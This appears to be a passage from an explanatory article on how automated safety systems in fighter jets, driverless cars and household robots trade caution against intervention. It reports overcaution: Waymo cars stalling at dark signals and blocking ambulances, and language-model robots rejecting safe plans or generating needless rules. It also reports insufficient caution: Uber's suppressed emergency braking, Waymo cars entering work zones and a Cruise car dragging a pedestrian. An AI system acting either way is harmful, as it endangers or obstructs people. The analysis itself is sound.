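In canyons, the engineers gave up some protection to reduce needless pull-ups. Because the software keeps the highest point in each distance band, it could treat a canyon wall as ground straight ahead, and in early tests this kept pilots from flying as low as they wanted. The software now scans a narrower area when it detects that a pilot is flying low on purpose.

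Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about their trust in the system and found that its avoidance of false alarms mattered most. The pilots also wanted the recovery to be aggressive, using much of what the aircraft can do, which allows it to start later than a gentle pull-up could. Two other things helped the pilots trust the system: it flies the same wings-level 5 g pull-up they had learned to fly themselves, and two arrows on the head-up display move together as the recovery approaches. However, test pilots had seen the system work many times, so squadron pilots may have been slower to trust it.

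### Test flights and saves

The collision avoidance system saved an aircraft during a test in 1995, long before the system entered service. A fault made an automated bombing system start a 5 g barrel roll toward the ground from 500 feet. The collision avoidance system took over at 420 feet, and the aircraft got no lower than 290 feet. The pilot reacted half a second after the system did. According to the analysis Suplisson quotes, that delay would have taken the aircraft another 475 feet down, to 185 feet below ground level.

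In the main test programme, which ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, said the system never failed. Even if those recoveries were representative of real emergencies, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.18%, at 95% confidence.

By the end of 2014, all operational F-16s of the newer Block 40 and 50 versions had the system, and the F-35 followed in 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory's web page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. In 2006, the Pentagon forecast that it would save 11 pilots and 17 aircraft in the F-16 fleet by 2025, so the number of pilots saved is close to the forecast, but the number of aircraft is about a third lower. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes a save in which a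 student pilot's jet fell from about 17,000 feet to 8,760 feet and reached 652 knots before the recovery began. The whole event took less than 30 seconds.

The FAA VAIL Project says that no F-16 has crashed in this way in the more than eight years since the installation, but it gives no accident data. The Air Force also counts a crash as preventable only if the aircraft was fully functioning and had its landing gear up, so flying into a hill with the gear down does not count as a failure of the system. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2016 that a test squadron was still testing fixes for problems found in service.

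### Two fighters on a collision course

A related system for preventing mid-air collisions has less room for error. In training, fighter pilots may fly as close as 500 feet to each other. Turner, Lehmann and colleagues conclude in *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft* (2012) that the system must act late enough to let the aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other, but early enough to prevent contact despite errors in their estimated positions.

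Suppose each estimated position may be off by 100 feet and each aircraft extends 25 feet from its centre. To rule out a collision, the system has to keep the estimated positions at least 250 feet apart, which is well under the training limit. If each position may be off by 250 feet, the distance rises to 550 feet, and the system would interrupt passes that the rules allow. Only better position data would then prevent these interruptions without risking a collision.

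The aircraft also have to move in compatible directions. Each one considers three manoeuvres at a time, from a set of nine, and sends the predicted paths to the others by data link. With four aircraft, the software may have to compare 3⁴ = 81 combinations. It surrounds each predicted path with a cone that covers the uncertainty, and starts the manoeuvres when two cones touch. If the cones already overlap, it does nothing, because the chosen manoeuvres might make matters worse, and doing no harm again takes priority over preventing the collision. Most manoeuvres last two or three seconds, and the software ends any still running after 4.5 seconds.

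An earlier version consistently prevented collisions in flight tests in 2003, but the data link sometimes failed and pilots did not always accept the manoeuvres. Turner and colleagues planned to fly the new version in 2014. AFRL has since described a combined system for avoiding air and ground collisions as close to entering service.

### Crashes caused and crashes prevented

A system that can take the controls can also cause a crash. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification Roadmap*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) propose a way to certify such systems for small civil aircraft. They wrote the report for the FAA, but it is not FAA policy, and they work for a company that has flight-tested an experimental system of this kind. They compare harm and benefit with a risk ratio, which regulators already use for the systems that keep airliners from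 colliding:

risk ratio = (collisions it cannot prevent + collisions it fails to prevent + collisions it causes) / (collisions without the system).

A ratio below 1 means that the system makes flying safer overall. Suppose 100 aircraft would hit the ground without the system. With it, 10 still crash because the system is inactive when the landing gear is down. It fails to save another 2 and causes 3 new crashes, so the ratio is 15/100, or 0.15. If a more sensitive trigger reduced the failures from 2 to 1 but raised the new crashes from 3 to 6, the ratio would rise to 0.17. The system would save more of the aircraft already in danger, but more people would die overall.

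LeClair and colleagues propose these limits:

| Event | Highest permitted rate |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation, cruising at least 1,000 ft above mountains | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Nuisance activation, continuous flight at the lowest permitted clearance over mountains | 1 in 10 flight hours |
| False activation that creates a collision risk, en route | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| False activation that creates a collision risk, near an airport | 1 in 10,000 flight hours |

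The limits on dangerous false activations seem high. US general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents from all causes per 100,000 flight hours in 2019, the FAA's baseline year. If every permitted false activation en route ended in a fatal crash, the system would roughly double that rate. To keep the risk ratio below 1, pilots would have to notice and override nearly all of these activations. LeClair and colleagues therefore call for distinct alerts, a manual disconnect and an emergency procedure. They acknowledge that a pilot in cloud must check other instruments to tell whether an activation is false, which reduces the safety margin.

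They also propose that the system should fail less often than an average pilot would from the same point. In their example, 1 in 1,000 such situations would end in a crash without the system, so it has to fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000. To show this with 95% confidence from test flights alone, engineers would need about 3,000 successful recoveries in a row, nearly twice as many as in the F-16 programme. LeClair and colleagues recommend large numbers of simulations instead.

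The comparison with an average pilot is flawed because the later the system acts, the fewer pilots could still save themselves. A late trigger therefore makes the requirement easier to meet without making the system any better.

### When the pilot or the recovery is less capable

A late trigger makes sense only if the pilot avoids the ground on almost every flight without help. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more boldly. They could use the arrows on the display to judge how low they can go. The system would then have to prevent crashes that it had made more likely, and we can't tell from the record of saves how many of those there are.

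The recovery also has to work from wherever the pilot has flown. An F-16 can climb over most obstacles, so one manoeuvre is enough. A transport aircraft might have to start climbing miles before a mountain, long before its pilots would think of turning away. Software for slower aircraft therefore checks at least three escapes: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. It needs to act only when the last available escape is about to become impossible, so checking more escapes lets it intervene later.

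It is unclear how late that trigger should be. Lyons and colleagues believe that the time pilots find acceptable is the same for all aircraft, but Suplisson writes that nobody has measured it for large military aircraft and that each type needs its own flight tests. Based on limited flight tests, LeClair and colleagues consider 4 to 10 seconds acceptable for a disoriented civilian pilot, compared with 1.5 seconds for the F-16. Civil autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, so their recoveries need more room and time.

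## Driverless cars: the 2018 Tempe crash and Waymo's stoppages

Driverless cars have failed from both too little caution and too much. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman whom its sensors had detected more than five seconds earlier. Uber's engineers had delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo robotaxis standing at dark traffic lights until remote staff confirmed they could go. In both cases the software relied on a person who did not respond in time, but the Uber car kept driving in the meantime while the Waymo cars stood still.

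### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. It was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s) at night on a dry, lit road, with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

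| Time before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | vehicle | no path predicted |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | other | stationary |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
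| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | bicycle | in the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | bicycle | in the car's lane; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | – | operator takes the wheel |

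The system tracked the woman until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever its classification of her changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it had no record of her movement and treated her as stationary. If a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted her path from how such objects usually move. Vehicles and bicycles usually follow their lane, so it expected her to travel along the adjacent lane, not across it.

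Even the correct label might not have helped at first, because the software did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might want to cross. It could predict a crossing only from movement observed while the person was labeled a "pedestrian". Yet Uber trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

An early response would have needed only mild braking. When the radar first detected the woman, the car was about 107 m away and could have stopped with a steady deceleration of 1.8 m/s². At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 m away and needed 2.7 m/s². By the time the system recognised the emergency, only about 22 m remained and the car needed 8.4 m/s². Its maximum on that road was about 9 m/s², according to police tests.

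### One second without braking

Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. It then began "action suppression", holding back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, unless the operator took over sooner. It did not alert the operator when that second began. In Tempe, the car covered about 19 of the last 22 m before the crash during that second.

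Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres for no reason. That worry was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard with nothing in its way is more likely to be hit from behind. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The investigators do not say how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

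The rule for what happened after the one-second delay is harder to defend, because the system held back from hard braking when a crash was most certain. The car braked if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, and did not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the crash. The software could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² per second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, but it had only 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had started braking at once, the car would still have hit the woman at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. If the full 9 m/s² of braking had been available instantly, the car would have stopped just short of her. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, but she might have walked clear if the car had arrived even slightly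 later.

### Every layer relied on another

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands to follow.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Volvo's system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The same model of Volvo either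 missed the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

Only the operator was left to prevent the crash, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward it. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and back up about 1 second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash.

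The operator's distraction clearly broke Uber's rules, but the company had made it more likely. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. People are also bad at watching for failures that seldom happen, and she had already completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode.

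| Layer | Missing caution | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Past positions after a change of label | A steady, correct label |
| Planning | Allowance for people crossing away from crosswalks | Perception labelling them as pedestrians for long enough |
| Emergency braking | Immediate braking, and hard braking to soften a crash | The operator |
| Volvo's safeguard | All warnings and automatic braking | Uber's software and the operator |
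| Supervision | A second employee and regular video checks | One person's attention |

The F-16's automatic recovery also starts late, but it then pulls up hard, whereas Uber's delay ended with a sound and a gradual slowdown.

### The Board's findings and Uber's changes

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the fact that the pedestrian, who was impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk.

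On action suppression, the investigators accepted that a short delay may be reasonable in an experimental system. Their objection was to combining it with a refusal to brake for an unavoidable crash, after Uber had removed other protections. Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with these changes:

- The software keeps an object's past positions when its label changes.
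- It considers that a pedestrian may cross anywhere.
- It brakes without the one-second delay, even if braking can only soften the crash, and may build up the braking four times as fast.
- Volvo's warning and braking systems stay on. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system's braking command takes priority.
- Two employees ride in each car, and a camera system sounds a chime if the one in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

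In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 88 m away and braked in time. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, which suggests the delay had been avoidable. However, Uber was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. At 25 mph a car stops in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph, so the software can wait longer before braking. The same settings might cause more false alarms at the old speed.

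### Why Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. When a car's software has low confidence about a situation, it can send a query to remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025).

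The cars could handle dark traffic signals by treating them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But sometimes a car requested confirmation before crossing and did not move until it got an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution".

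Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. Some signals were out by noon, but the company noticed no significant problem for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began to park its cars or recall them to depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, staff or first responders had to retrieve the car. Some public accounts confuse the number of stops with the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice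 as many as were in the area. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the 1,593 figure overstates the problem with dark signals.

### How a short check became a long queue

A single confirmation check causes little delay if somebody answers promptly, but the power cut left hundreds of cars needing answers during the same few hours.

As an invented example, suppose each car sends one request per hour of driving during a blackout, and the remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute. With 400 cars, fewer than 7 requests arrive per minute, and hardly any car waits. With 800 cars, more than 13 would arrive per minute, so a queue builds up. It stops growing once 200 cars are waiting, because waiting cars send no new requests and the other 600 send only 10 a minute. Each car then waits about 20 minutes for an answer. Each car added beyond 600 increases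 the number standing still by one, on average.

Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to release them in a particular order. Smith also suspects that the industry has poor systems for sorting requests when there are too many.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. In the example, halving the requests would eliminate the queue without extra staff. Whether fewer requests also make crossings riskier depends on how often remote staff used to correct the car, and Waymo gives no figure for that in its accounts of the blackout. If staff nearly always confirmed the car's choice, the requests mostly added delay.

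### Who was stuck behind the cars

In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), San Francisco's agencies described the effects of the stoppages. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. One bus or tram was held up for 41 minutes. SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

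In a third fire department incident, at 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo to let other crews through. This was well before the backlog that Waymo describes, so faster answers to confirmation requests might not have prevented it.

The procedure for removing a stuck car also failed. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it probably on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. First responders moved at least four cars themselves, although Waymo knew of only two. The power cut had overloaded the hotline as well as the remote staff who were supposed to keep the cars moving.

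There had been warnings in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times in one afternoon without an effective response and the mayor had to text Waymo. Power cuts are also common. The head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that "California loses power all the time."

City leaders in Austin, Texas, said that Waymos had obstructed emergency services, including during the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found hundreds of reported incidents of various kinds across several cities. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

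### Driving on past a closure

Some of those incidents involved too little caution. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area and three other places after a passenger said a robotaxi had driven through an active work zone. In June it recalled 3,871 cars because they could drive at speed into lanes closed for roadworks, according to UA.News' *Waymo suspends robotaxi rides on US highways*, relaying a report by the car site InsideEVs.

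Incidents continued after Waymo resumed freeway service. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a construction zone on a Bay Area freeway. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars during a traffic break, in which officers weave across all lanes to slow everyone behind them. So either the June fix was incomplete or it did not cover these cars.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they repeatedly entered active construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo suspended its commercial freeway rides nationwide the same day, but continued freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel. It said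 the recent construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

On 20 November, Waymo issued another recall, which it is carrying out as a software update. The recall covers closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. In Hogan's view, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the cars struggle in both situations because a person on the road has temporarily replaced the written rules, which the cars otherwise handle well.

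That difficulty can make a car too cautious or not cautious enough. In December, a car that waited for confirmation at a dark traffic signal was too cautious if the way was clear. A car that drives toward a construction crew because the map shows an open lane is not cautious enough. An engineer cannot correct both errors by making the car more or less cautious everywhere.

The two problems can occur at the same intersection. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some of the dark signals. Waymo responded to the stoppages by letting its cars cross such intersections "more decisively". That is right if drivers are taking turns but dangerous if an officer is holding traffic back, so crossing more decisively makes the car safer only if it can detect the officer.

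### Weighing the stoppages against the crash record

When Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, it reported that its cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance, and 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians, according to CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways*.

A comparison like this needs an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed on similar roads, and Waymo benefits if that estimate is high. But the claimed gap is so wide that even if the estimate were double the true rate, Waymo's cars would still have had 82% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

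The figure has other, more important limits. It came out as public freeway rides were starting, so it is weak evidence about the roads where California has now banned the cars. Waymo's mileage is also too little to compare death rates, because the company had driven more than 100 million miles by December 2025 and US roads see little more than one death over that distance. A crash rate also leaves out harm from delay, so if a patient had died in the ambulance that waited 40 minutes, the rate would not have included that death.

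WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) includes comments from two outside experts, who weigh the record differently. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco accepts that the data show that autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers, but says the vehicles often fail to understand context. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the November incidents concerning and welcomed the ban.

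If Waymo's figures are roughly right, replacing its cars with human drivers because of the stoppages would probably increase the number of serious injuries on city streets. That does not excuse the stoppages, because staffing the hotline better or suspending service earlier would not make the cars worse at avoiding crashes.

### When stopping is safe

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a driverless car should reach when it cannot continue driving. Arizona's rules give a complete stop as an example. Smith wants the definition to set a minimum standard. Under that standard, a pause in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not stop, might not qualify.

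Whether a stop is safe depends partly on the speed of the traffic behind. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react to a stationary car and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 26 m to stop from 25 mph and 104 m from 65 mph. A stop that only annoys people on a city street can therefore cause a crash on a freeway. A driverless car on a freeway needs to recognise a closure early enough to slow down gradually or leave the road.

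Pulling over is sometimes worse than stopping in place. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The car detected the collision and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), according to CBS News' *Cruise suspends driverless robotaxi operations nationwide*. The car should have stayed where it was because a person was under it, but it should move if an ambulance is behind it, so a single fixed fallback would get one of these cases wrong.

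Passengers are usually fairly safe in a stationary car on a slow street. The people harmed by the stop are often outside the car, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance, and Waymo's software cannot detect all of them. The larger the fleet, the more often a stopped car will block someone, and a shared cause can stop many cars at once. SFMTA therefore wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises with the city to test them.

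More remote staff would help in another power cut, but perhaps not in an earthquake. If the mobile network also fails, the cars may be unable to request help, and only those that can get out of the way on their own will do so.

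## Household robots with language models: rejecting a plan or adjusting the motion

Stopping can also be unsafe for a household robot, which may be carrying a hot pan or a full glass. Many newer household robots use a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data. If the robot is told to clean up the living room, a language model writes a plan from skills such as going to a place or picking up an object. The plan can be wrong in ways a collision check would never detect. Kim and colleagues, who introduced the term conservatism allocation, give the examples of throwing away something the owner wanted to keep and putting a hot pan on wood.

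A position paper proposes two checks outside the language model. One can reject the plan, the other can adjust the motion, and the two coordinate how strict they are. The paper has no experiments, so its numbers are illustrations.

### A monitor and two gates

The design has three parts:

- The monitoring layer rates the risk. It may compare what the camera detected with a depth sensor, or ask a second language model whether the plan makes sense.
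- The decision gate accepts or rejects plans. After a rejection, the robot makes a new plan or asks the user what they meant.
- The action gate is a safety filter on the motor commands, for example one built on a control barrier function.

Each gate catches failures that the other can't. The action gate can keep a knife away from people, but it can't assess whether the robot should hand someone a knife at all. The decision gate can assess that, but it is too slow to correct an arm that drifts off its path.

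Kim and colleagues claim that if each gate independently applies its strictest criterion, caution accumulates and the robot rejects plans too early, changes its motions too much and stops unnecessarily. This follows from the design, because a plan has to pass both gates. Suppose the decision gate forbids moving hot objects while a child is in the room, and the action gate can reliably keep a hot pan 1 m away from the child. In a large kitchen the action gate would be enough, but the decision gate rejects the plan first.

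Their remedy is conditional approval, in which the decision gate approves a plan provided that the action gate can enforce the margins the plan needs. The decision gate rejects the plan or asks a human only if the action gate reports that it can't enforce them.

### A hot pan and a child

In the main example, a robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks toward its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children rejects the plan, and the robot stops with the pan in its gripper. In the coordinated version, the robot keeps a clearance of 1.0 m because the pan is hot, instead of the 0.3 m it would keep to avoid a collision. It also slows down and takes the pan to a spot farther from the child.

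Written out as a procedure, the decision looks like this:

1. The monitoring layer recognises the hot pan and the child, and predicts where the child may be over the next few seconds.
2. It draws a keep-out region around those positions, with a radius of 1.0 m.
3. The action gate checks whether the robot can stay outside the region, if necessary by slowing down, taking another route or putting the pan somewhere else.
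4. If it can, the decision gate approves the plan on that condition, and the action gate enforces the distance.
5. If it can't, the decision gate rejects the plan or asks a human.

Suppose the kitchen is 3 m wide, the robot with its pan takes up 0.6 m, and the child is sitting against one wall and takes up 0.4 m. The robot can pass with up to 2.0 m between them, so the decision gate approves. In a kitchen 1.5 m wide, the gap is at most 0.5 m, which would be enough for a cold pan but not for a hot one. If there is no other way to the counter, the action gate reports that it can't keep the distance, and the robot has to escalate.

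Kim and colleagues don't say what the robot should do with the pan while it waits for an answer after rejecting the plan. In another position paper, *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot must be able to fail at a task safely, which includes stabilising or putting down whatever it holds. In the narrow kitchen, the robot could return the pan to the stove and ask an adult to move the child. Choosing a fallback place for the pan before picking it up would be safer still.

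Even an ordinary stop has to suit what the robot is carrying. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22.3 degrees and spilling it. When the stop accounted for the liquid's motion, it took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted only 5.3 degrees. *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026) describes an emergency stop of this kind, which finds the fastest way to brake without spilling. The action gate has to allow for the extra 0.14 seconds when it calculates whether the robot can keep its distance.

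The action gate can approve an unsafe action or reject a safe one. Its approval depends on the predicted movement of the child, who at 1 m/s crosses the whole margin in one second. Its rejection may be too cautious. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review, describes some filters that check only whether the robot could switch to its backup manoeuvre after the next short interval. A robot halfway past a table might fail that check, even though one more second of driving would bring it to a place where it could stop safely. Gatekeeper, one of the reviewed methods, reduces this problem by trying several switching times. With conditional approval, a needless rejection by the gate leads to a rejected plan, so the quality of this check matters more than in a filter that works alone.

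### Why a single risk score is not enough

The procedure works only if the monitoring layer reports the risk in a form the action gate can use. A safety filter can use a region of space directly, because it already works with distances to forbidden regions. A score such as "risk 0.8" does not specify where the danger is or how far the robot should stay from it, so the action gate can only stop the robot above some threshold or add the same margin everywhere.

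Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a warehouse robot that is unsure of an object's position in poor light. Its uncertainty is ellipsoidal, so the action gate adds 8 cm of margin in the direction where the estimate is worst and 2 cm where it is best. Suppose a gripper 10 cm wide has to reach between two jars. With 8 cm of margin on each side, it needs a 26 cm gap. If the large error lies along the direction of reach, 2 cm on each side is enough, and the gripper fits through a 14 cm gap.

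Marking risky regions does not help with every kind of doubt, though. In another of the paper's examples, a robot told to pick up a red cup near a glass vase is unsure which object to take. The monitoring layer turns that doubt into a map of risky places, and the arm slows down near them. Slowing down may save the vase, but the robot can still pick up the wrong cup, so it should ask which one to take.

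Tsai and colleagues describe a danger that is hard to express as a distance from the robot. In their example, a lamp's cord is caught around the handle of a pitcher near the edge of a table. The robot's arm can stay well clear of the pitcher and still pull it off the table by moving the lamp. The monitoring layer would have to detect that the lamp and pitcher are connected and limit how far the lamp may move.

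*Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, describes a system that does pass on predicted dangers as regions. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, predicts events such as a fixture falling over. The system converts each prediction into the space the object may occupy, with a calibrated allowance for error, and checks whether the robot's backup manoeuvre would avoid that space. In simulations with a four-legged robot, 99.3% of runs were safe, compared with 43.3% for a filter that considered only obstacles' current positions. This comparison shows the value of predicting the event, but not how much worse a single score would have done.

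### Rules inferred from what the robot sees

The nearest tests of the wider idea concern safety rules that depend on context. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, built a system called CORE for robots that drive or walk through unfamiliar buildings. It works in three stages:

1. A vision-language model looks at the camera image and writes rules with four operators: on, near, around and between. For example, it may mark the area around a wet floor sign or between two traffic cones as unsafe.
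2. Image software finds these objects and projects the safe and unsafe areas onto a floor map with cells of 0.2 m. A cell counts as safe if at least half of the observations of it were safe.
3. A barrier function keeps the robot inside the safe area.

The researchers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential street. In 30 of the 60 runs, the original controller headed somewhere unsafe, such as a coned-off area, and in the other 30 its route was safe. They compared CORE with a version that received the correct rules in advance, a version whose language model had to write the rules before seeing the place, and a filter that only avoided obstacles.

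| Method | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| CORE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Rules written in advance | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The last row is zero because the researchers deliberately chose dangers that obstacle avoidance does not cover. The comparison with rules written in advance is more informative. Looking at the scene raised the number of dangerous tasks prevented from 5 to 28 without making the robot refuse more safe ones.

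On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 safe tasks and 13 of 15 unsafe ones. In one failure, the model wrote a rule that was too strict and blocked a safe route. In the others, CORE missed an object or put the unsafe area in the wrong place. The filter never failed to enforce a correctly placed boundary in either test, so better perception would help more than a stricter filter.

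CORE also has a probabilistic guarantee that at least 90% of journeys stay out of unsafe areas. The guarantee depends on how often the model detects unsafe areas, which the researchers estimated from 100 images of their own test environments. The detection rate may be different in a home that looks different. Even if the guarantee holds, it allows up to one unsafe journey in ten, which is far too many for a robot that carries hot pans past children.

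### A cup of water above a laptop

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, developed a filter for a robot arm whose rules depend on what it is holding. The arm may move a dry sponge over a laptop, for example, but not a cup of water. The system first builds a labelled 3D map from 50 to 200 images. It then asks a language model three kinds of question:

- Which positions relative to each object are unsafe? If the answer is "above the laptop", the filter extends the laptop's forbidden region upward to the limit of the arm's reach.
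- Does the arm need extra caution near an object? If so, the filter lowers the limit on how fast the arm may approach the boundary, the same kind of setting that moved the braking point in cruise control. In one demonstration, the cautious arm could approach only a quarter as fast.
- May the arm rotate what it is holding? If not, the filter penalises rotation, which is a preference and not a strict limit.

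People steered the arm by remote control along 40 paths for each method. The table shows the average share of time in which the arm broke at least one rule, for four of the eight combinations of scene and object:

| Scene and held object | No filter | Geometric filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books, cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
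| Balloons and paper towel, knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The semantic filter had no violations in the other four combinations either. But this shows only that the arm obeyed the rules the system had generated, not that the rules were correct. Brunke and colleagues checked the generated rules against a set of more than 50 correct ones. When they asked the language model about one object and one relationship at a time, it found 99% of the correct rules, but only 60% of the rules it proposed were correct and the rest were needless. When they asked for all the rules at once, it found 78%, and only 29% of its proposals were correct.

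Missing a rule can cause an accident, while a needless rule only restricts the arm, so 99% and 60% may be a sensible balance. The needless rules still make the robot more cautious, though, and the table of violations does not show this. The researchers also tuned their questions on the same set of rules, so the model may do worse on new rules. In the robot tests, they asked each question about positions several times and took the majority answer, which probably removes some mistakes.

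In a small test of moving bottles, the needless rules did not noticeably slow people down. They completed the task 132 times an hour with the filter and broke no rules, while without it they completed the task 120 times an hour and spent 5% of the time in violation. Nothing in any of the scenes moved unless the robot moved it, so the tests did not cover events like a child entering the room.

### The missing comparison

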